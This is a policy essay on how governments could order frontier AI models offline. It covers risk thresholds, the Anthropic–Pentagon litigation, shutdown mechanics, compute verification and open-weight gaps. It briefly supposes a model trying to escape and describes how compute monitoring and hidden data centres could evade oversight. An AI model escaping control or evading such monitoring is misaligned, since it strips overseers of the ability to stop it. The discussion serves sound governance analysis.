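Officials who follow the rule will often stop models that turn out not to be dangerous. If they always acted at exactly 4%, this would happen with 24 out of 25 orders. Those 25 orders would cost $5 billion and prevent an average of $5 billion in harm, so they would just break even. The companies would see 24 mistakes, while the disaster that officials prevented might never become visible. A regulator would need strong political protection to keep using this power.

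### When the harm is enormous and the probability is a guess

The rule is much less helpful for the largest dangers. Suppose H is $100 trillion, nearly a year of the world's output, and C and e stay the same. A week's shutdown is then worthwhile if p is above 1 in 250,000. No evaluator can distinguish a chance of 1 in 250,000 from 1 in 25 million, so an official could use a guess to justify stopping any frontier model every week.

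The same guesswork can justify leaving the model on. A company could claim that its model has a 1-in-250,000 chance of helping defenders avert an equally large disaster, and nobody could refute that either. If the argument works for any model, and supports leaving it on as well as shutting it down, it gives an official no reason to choose either.

Part of the answer is to estimate e honestly. If three rival models offer the same help, shutting down one of them prevents very little, so e is small. With e at 1 in 1,000, the minimum p in this example rises from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 500. That minimum is still low, but evidence about a particular model can help show whether p reaches it. An official should also have to point to something that has changed, such as a failed containment test.

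For dangers on this scale, it makes more sense to hold the developer to a risk limit set publicly in advance. Setting the limit still involves guesswork, but people can debate it before a launch or an emergency puts them under pressure.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials who can act on a 4% chance can also misuse that power on a pretext. Critics can cite the Pentagon's recent decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although that decision barred the company from government work and did not take a model off the public market.

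The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the federal government. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for the ban on contractors.

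In August, the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Some of the best evidence was the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, days before the government declared the company a threat to it. The Pentagon also continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic after the ban.

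The ruling also shows how a hearing can prevent a mistake. The government set out its whole rationale in a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three actions. It mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government did not dispute this. The Northern District of California concluded that advance notice would have let the company correct the misunderstanding, and that the government had shown no urgency to justify skipping it.

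A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding by two votes to one a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under another law. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's concern, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also accepted that giving the company prompt notice after the designation, with a chance to respond, was fair enough.

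Both results could stand because the two courts applied different laws, but the courts disagree about how much explanation the government owes a company before it acts. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

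Winning in one court settled little for Anthropic in practice. A week after the California ruling, a senior Pentagon official announced that the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

This risk of abuse isn't a reason to deny governments all power over dangerous models, because it exists even without an AI law. The Pentagon used existing procurement laws, and the Commerce Department used export controls in June. A narrow law that required a hearing could reduce the risk, provided that Congress also limited the use of the older laws for the same purpose. People's views of such powers also depend on who holds them. Masnick (2026) points out that technology investors who had warned of the Biden administration shutting down powerful AI cheered when the Trump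 administration did so in June.

Judges will still have to decide how far to trust officials. Just Security suggests that courts should defer to the military's operational judgement about whether it can use a model, unless there is evidence in the record that the stated reason is a pretext. This distinction is sensible, but judges can apply it much more easily after months of litigation than just after an order is issued.

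### Speech, secrecy and expertise

One free-speech objection is that officials may punish a company for its opinions, as the California judge found. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so puts protected expression at risk. Written criteria help here because a company can compare its treatment with that of a rival that crossed the same threshold without speaking out.

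The other danger is that an order suppresses the model's output and restricts the people who use it to write or learn. US courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In a 2025 case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to rule that it did. If courts decide that it does, they may treat an order that stops a model in advance as a prior restraint, which they view with great suspicion. A government's order would be legally safer if it blocked only a specific function, such as producing working attack code.

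Secrecy creates a different kind of unfairness. The White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models to selected companies, but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published. A small company cannot prepare for a test it has not read about, while its larger rivals can. Publishing the framework without the classified benchmark would remove much of the larger companies' advantage.

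Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that officials can judge models at all. Lyons argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs, so certifying a model as safe would give false reassurance. Instead, Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs, and notes that Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos without being ordered to.

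Lyons is right that nobody can certify a frontier model as safe, but an official deciding on a halt has the easier task of judging whether a particular danger is likely enough to justify a particular step. The developer faces the same uncertainty and has more to gain than the official from ignoring it. Lawsuits also work badly for the largest harms, since a company that caused $1 trillion in damage could not pay for it.

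In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat regulators' lack of expertise as a reason to choose their powers carefully. They argue that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. They recommend starting with broad principles under close oversight, building expertise urgently, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. An act-or-explain trigger fits that advice fairly well, because it sets a specific threshold but leaves the response open.

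### Objections to automatic triggers

Automatic triggers would avoid some of the problems with discretion. They would apply whether or not a company had criticised the president, and the company could not lobby for more time. Specific rules are also more certain and easier to enforce, as Schuett and colleagues note, but they encourage box-ticking and date quickly. In AI, a single new model could make a trigger out of date.

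A legislature could keep triggers from becoming outdated by making each one expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it. It could make them harder to game by having independent evaluators check how the developer measures the indicator. Neither step would help with a danger that the indicator doesn't measure, so officials would still need some power to act even when a model had not crossed any threshold.

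Outsiders could also set off an automatic trigger on purpose. If ten severe bypasses took a model offline, a rival company or a hostile state could produce ten bypasses and deprive a country's hospitals and banks of the model. The stock market is less vulnerable to this, because pushing the S&P 500 down by 7% would cost an enormous amount of money. An investigation into who was behind the bypasses would stop some of these attempts, but only if it came before the shutdown.

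Chance alone would also trip the trigger occasionally, and even a real increase in risk may not justify a shutdown. Suppose each of the ten bypasses has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion attack. The expected harm for the week is $10 million, so a $200 million shutdown would cost 20 times the harm it could prevent. A stricter classifier that stopped half the bypasses would prevent $5 million in expected harm a week, which would easily justify a weekly cost of $2 million.

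Automatic triggers suit steps that cause little disruption and end on their own, such as stopping a training run, saving the logs or notifying a regulator. A rise in safeguard bypasses should prompt an investigation and require an official to act or explain why not. A count of bypasses should not automatically trigger a long shutdown, because a shutdown is too disruptive and would be too easy to provoke.

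### Limits on an order

The law behind the Washington designation already has some useful safeguards. As the D.C. Circuit describes it, the head of the agency must state in writing that the action is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, though the agency can delay the notice if there is an urgent national security interest. The supplier has 60 days to go to court.

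These safeguards are only as good as the reasons officials have to give. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic complains in its petition that the Pentagon asserted urgency in a single sentence. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying the product, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. An AI law could require officials to state which indicator crossed which threshold, how likely they think the harm is, and why a filter or a restriction to vetted users would not be enough. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy is not a good reason to give the company no explanation.

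Court review also has to be much faster than it was here. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic filed its case in Washington on 9 March and got a decision on 25 September, 200 days later, even on an expedited schedule. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. It described the potential harm as "relatively contained" and financial, and weighed it against the military's needs during an active conflict. A company whose model went offline for 200 days would probably have lost most of its customers before it won its case.

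An expiry date would put the burden of moving quickly on the government. Under US federal court rules, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once. An even closer model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, may hold a film back only briefly, and must get a prompt decision from a court.

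Following that pattern, an official could halt a model for 72 hours, giving written reasons, while independent evaluators tested it. The halt would then end unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it for up to 14 days. Each further extension would need stronger evidence, because the losses from the halt would keep growing.

The order should also state how the model can return to service. After a jailbreak, for example, the model might return once evaluators find that the technique no longer gives attackers anything they couldn't get from weaker models. If the evaluators miss their deadline, the model should return under whatever milder restrictions are already in place, because otherwise an underfunded agency could keep it offline just by being slow.

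After an official orders a halt, someone else should check whether the order was right. Banking law requires this kind of review when a failed bank causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. An AI regulator would also need to review the halts it declined to order, because officials would learn to hesitate if reviews only looked for unnecessary shutdowns.

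## Carrying out an order: what can be switched off and what cannot

When an official orders a model offline, someone else has to switch it off, and the official needs a way to check that they did. In June, Anthropic was able to take two models down in under five hours because it controlled the service they ran on. The same order would have been much harder to carry out if customers had held copies, and impossible if Anthropic had published the weights.

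### Five places to stop a model

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Where | What stopping involves | Time | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Refusing all requests to the model, including from staff | Minutes to hours | Test requests and internal logs |
| Cloud resellers | Each host removes the model and redirects its customers | Hours to days | Test requests through every reseller |
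| Customers running copies | Each customer shuts down and deletes its copy | Days to weeks | Inspections, or copies that stop without a renewed licence |
| Training cluster | Halting the run and locking away saved versions | Seconds to hours | Inspectors, computing logs and power readings |
| Chip and data-centre supply | Refusing new chips, electricity or building permits | Months to years | Tracking chips from factory to data centre |

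A regulator can send a test request to check whether the public can still use a model, but would need internal logs or an evaluator inside the company to check whether the developer's staff still can.

Cloud hosts such as Amazon and Google also sell other developers' models. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider was still routing their requests to the suspended models, and to look for aliases, which are names in their software that may point to a suspended model without mentioning it. Regulators have a similar difficulty, because the name attached to an answer doesn't prove which model wrote it. To check whether a suspended model is still being sold under another name, evaluators could keep a private set of problems that only that model can solve and send them to the models still on sale.

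Some customers run closed models on their own secure systems, as the US military does with Claude. A developer could supply them with copies that stop working unless the developer renews a digital licence every week. But the Pentagon, which already feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, would probably refuse such copies.

Halting a training run is quick, and OpenAI's system is meant to do it within 35 seconds of an order. But the developer could resume the run elsewhere from saved versions of the half-trained model. The surest way to stop the chips is to cut their power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this a reliable last resort because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point.

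Cutting the power can also stop a lot of harmless work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a developer that has slowed its research and uses 20% of its computing to make models more capable and 51% to serve customers. If one data centre had the same mix, cutting its power to stop the capability work would also cut off the customers.

Restricting the supply of chips can limit the next model, but it does nothing about one already in use. A few companies control the supply. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory those processors need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

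### Checking what the chips are doing

A developer that halts one training run can soon start another, so a regulator has to keep checking for new runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how ready each one is for use. Methods governments could use now include cloud billing records, electricity readings, inspections, export controls and cutting off a cloud customer. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work.

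The most powerful hardware controls exist only as designs. In one design, thousands of small circuits on each chip would let the chip work only while it had a valid digital licence, so a government could stop the chip by not renewing the licence. In another, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into wide use. Even if work began today, a government could not rely on them to carry out an order before about the middle of 2032.

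Researchers are also working on ways to verify a developer's account of a training run. The developer would save snapshots of the model as it trained, and inspectors would rerun short stretches to see whether they got the same result. This could expose a false account, but it would not reveal a second, undeclared run. Secure methods for doing this are still unfinished.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips run only approved models from checking that training stays within a limit. Inspectors could do the first check by recomputing a sample of the models' answers. Limits on training are probably harder to verify, but they would let some training continue.

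A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 summary by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

Accounting for computing use may be the most practical place to start. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how much computing they use for research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. With that error, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000 of them.

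### What an order cannot reach

Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. A government could make websites take down the files. This would slow new users' access, but existing copies would still work.

Finding those copies is nearly impossible because a large open-weight model can run on one or two servers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect only data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has cooling equipment like that of an ordinary commercial building.

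Even large training sites could stay hidden. Public sources identify the companies that own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading open-weight models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. An order to stop such research would have to rely on people reporting it.

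Foreign developers can also ignore an order. While Anthropic's models were offline in June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that could match Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The US government could bar American companies from hosting such a model, but that would not affect copies abroad.

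### How much time a suspension buys

Suspending a closed model helps only until attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models in general ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

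The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October. The leading open-weight model was then Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

These figures depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on one public hacking benchmark in August, two months after Fable 5 came out.

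Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline on 12 June to comply with the June order, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks, although neither completed AISI's hardest one. Even if the order had never ended, it would therefore have kept this level of hacking ability from the public for at most 145 days, and for less time if another company had released a similar closed model sooner.

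An order to suspend a closed model gains less time the later it comes. If open-weight models are six months behind, suspending the model on its release day leaves six months before an open-weight model matches it, but suspending it five months later leaves only one. A suspension might lengthen the gap slightly, since rivals can't train their own models on the answers of a model that is offline.

How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose hospitals and banks have 10,000 serious software flaws and can repair 500 a month on their own, or 1,500 with the suspended model's help. In five months they would repair 7,500 if they kept access to the model, but only 2,500 if the suspension applied to them too.

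Defenders also have to install fixes quickly, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

### The exemption for open-weight models

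Three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models would not apply to open-weight ones (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models are less dangerous. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Another argument is that the US government cannot make Chinese developers submit to a review, so requiring one would mostly burden their American competitors.

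Open-weight models also have benefits. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on a version that no provider can withdraw. A hospital with its own copy would keep it if a government ordered the developer to shut down its service. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

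The main argument against the exemption is that officials can withdraw a closed model after release, but they have to catch a dangerous open-weight model before its developer publishes it. Open-weight models may also have weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI.

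In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the cyber risks of open models in October, after a wave of critical software flaws seemed to show that AI's cyber risks had become real. The flaws do not show how much of the problem came from open-weight models.

A blanket exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on the grounds that they are weak, because weak models would fall below the review's capability threshold anyway. The exemption only matters for models strong enough to need a review. The argument about Chinese competition is better, but it would also justify exempting closed American models. A short review with the same threshold for open and closed models would burden small developers less than a ban, and could catch a dangerous American model before it was irreversibly released.

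### Keeping hospitals and banks running

Suddenly shutting down an AI model could do serious harm if hospitals and banks have built the same model into essential software. The disruption could be similar to that of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

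Giving notice helps honest customers prepare, but it also lets attackers use the model as much as they can before the deadline. An order could block new accounts and hacking requests immediately, and give hospitals, banks and utilities three days to switch to an alternative. If the danger is that the model is trying to escape, giving any customer notice would be too risky.

Many customers could fall back on an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available in June. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check first whether their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed the switch. A hospital that has tested its software with one model needs to test any replacement before an emergency, because it may not read a patient's notes equally well.

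Security teams may need the suspended model. In June they waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. If officials had drawn up a list of approved organisations in advance, these teams might not have lost access. Such a list should include small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software, not just companies that already deal with the government.

Attackers can also gain access by stealing exempt accounts. If 100 organisations each gave 50 people access, and attackers stole 1 in 1,000 of those accounts, they would have five. The developer would need to monitor exempt accounts more closely than ordinary ones.

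Rehearsals would show whether any of these plans work. With its customers' agreement, a developer could send a small share of their requests to the fallback model for an hour once a quarter. Customers would find out what broke, and a regulator could time the switch. EU law already requires banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

### Penalties that deter

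A company that only cares about money will obey an order if the expected penalty for disobeying exceeds the gain:

d × F > G

Here d is the chance that the regulator catches the company, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by disobeying. Suppose secretly finishing a banned training run is worth $1 billion and the chance of getting caught is 20%. The fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the company. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is only $1.5 billion, which would be enough if the chance of getting caught were 70%.

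Paying people to report violations could raise that chance. Scher suggests copying a US programme that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected for breaches of securities law. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, someone who exposed the secret training run could receive $150 million to $450 million from a $1.5 billion fine. Few companies could be sure that nobody involved in a large training run would report it for that much money.

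Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine, but executives decide whether to obey an order. US executives who wilfully certify false financial reports can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify that a model was offline everywhere the company controlled it. The law should punish deliberate lies but not honest mistakes, so that staff remain willing to report problems.

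Criminal penalties might also deter researchers. Scher estimates that a ban on frontier AI research would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative.

Losing government contracts can hurt a company quickly, especially if other customers see the loss as a warning. But the threat is weak when the government depends on the company's model. Officials can also use it in unrelated disputes, as Anthropic accuses the Pentagon of doing. A law could limit such use by allowing the penalty only after a court finds that the company disobeyed an order.

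### Stopping a developer from moving away

Developers could try to escape an order by moving to a country with weaker rules, but few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A developer that left the United States would probably need American permission to take advanced chips with it. A smaller country has much less leverage, because a developer can stop selling there.

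Governments could discourage developers from moving by enforcing one another's orders. If one country suspended a model, cloud hosts in the others would stop serving it too, and no participating country would supply chips to a developer that had moved to avoid the order. The main chip suppliers that Koopmanschap and Barten list are based in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so an agreement among those four could cover much of the chip supply. US allies lost Fable 5 without warning in June, so they would probably want to see the evidence and have a say before enforcing an American order.

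An agreement that left out China would still have a large gap. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that Amodei says the United States should pause only if China does too. He rates the chances of a joint pause as "very low" but thinks it is worth trying for. The White House was drafting plans in August to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI frameworks, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). That could strengthen enforcement among US allies but make a deal with China harder.

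China and the United States would also each need a way to check that the other was complying. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice. The inspected country has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

A narrower deal might be easier to reach than a pause. The two governments could agree to delay publishing the weights of the models that are best at hacking while defenders in both countries use them to repair their systems. Z.ai already gives selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, so at least one leading Chinese developer takes some precautions.
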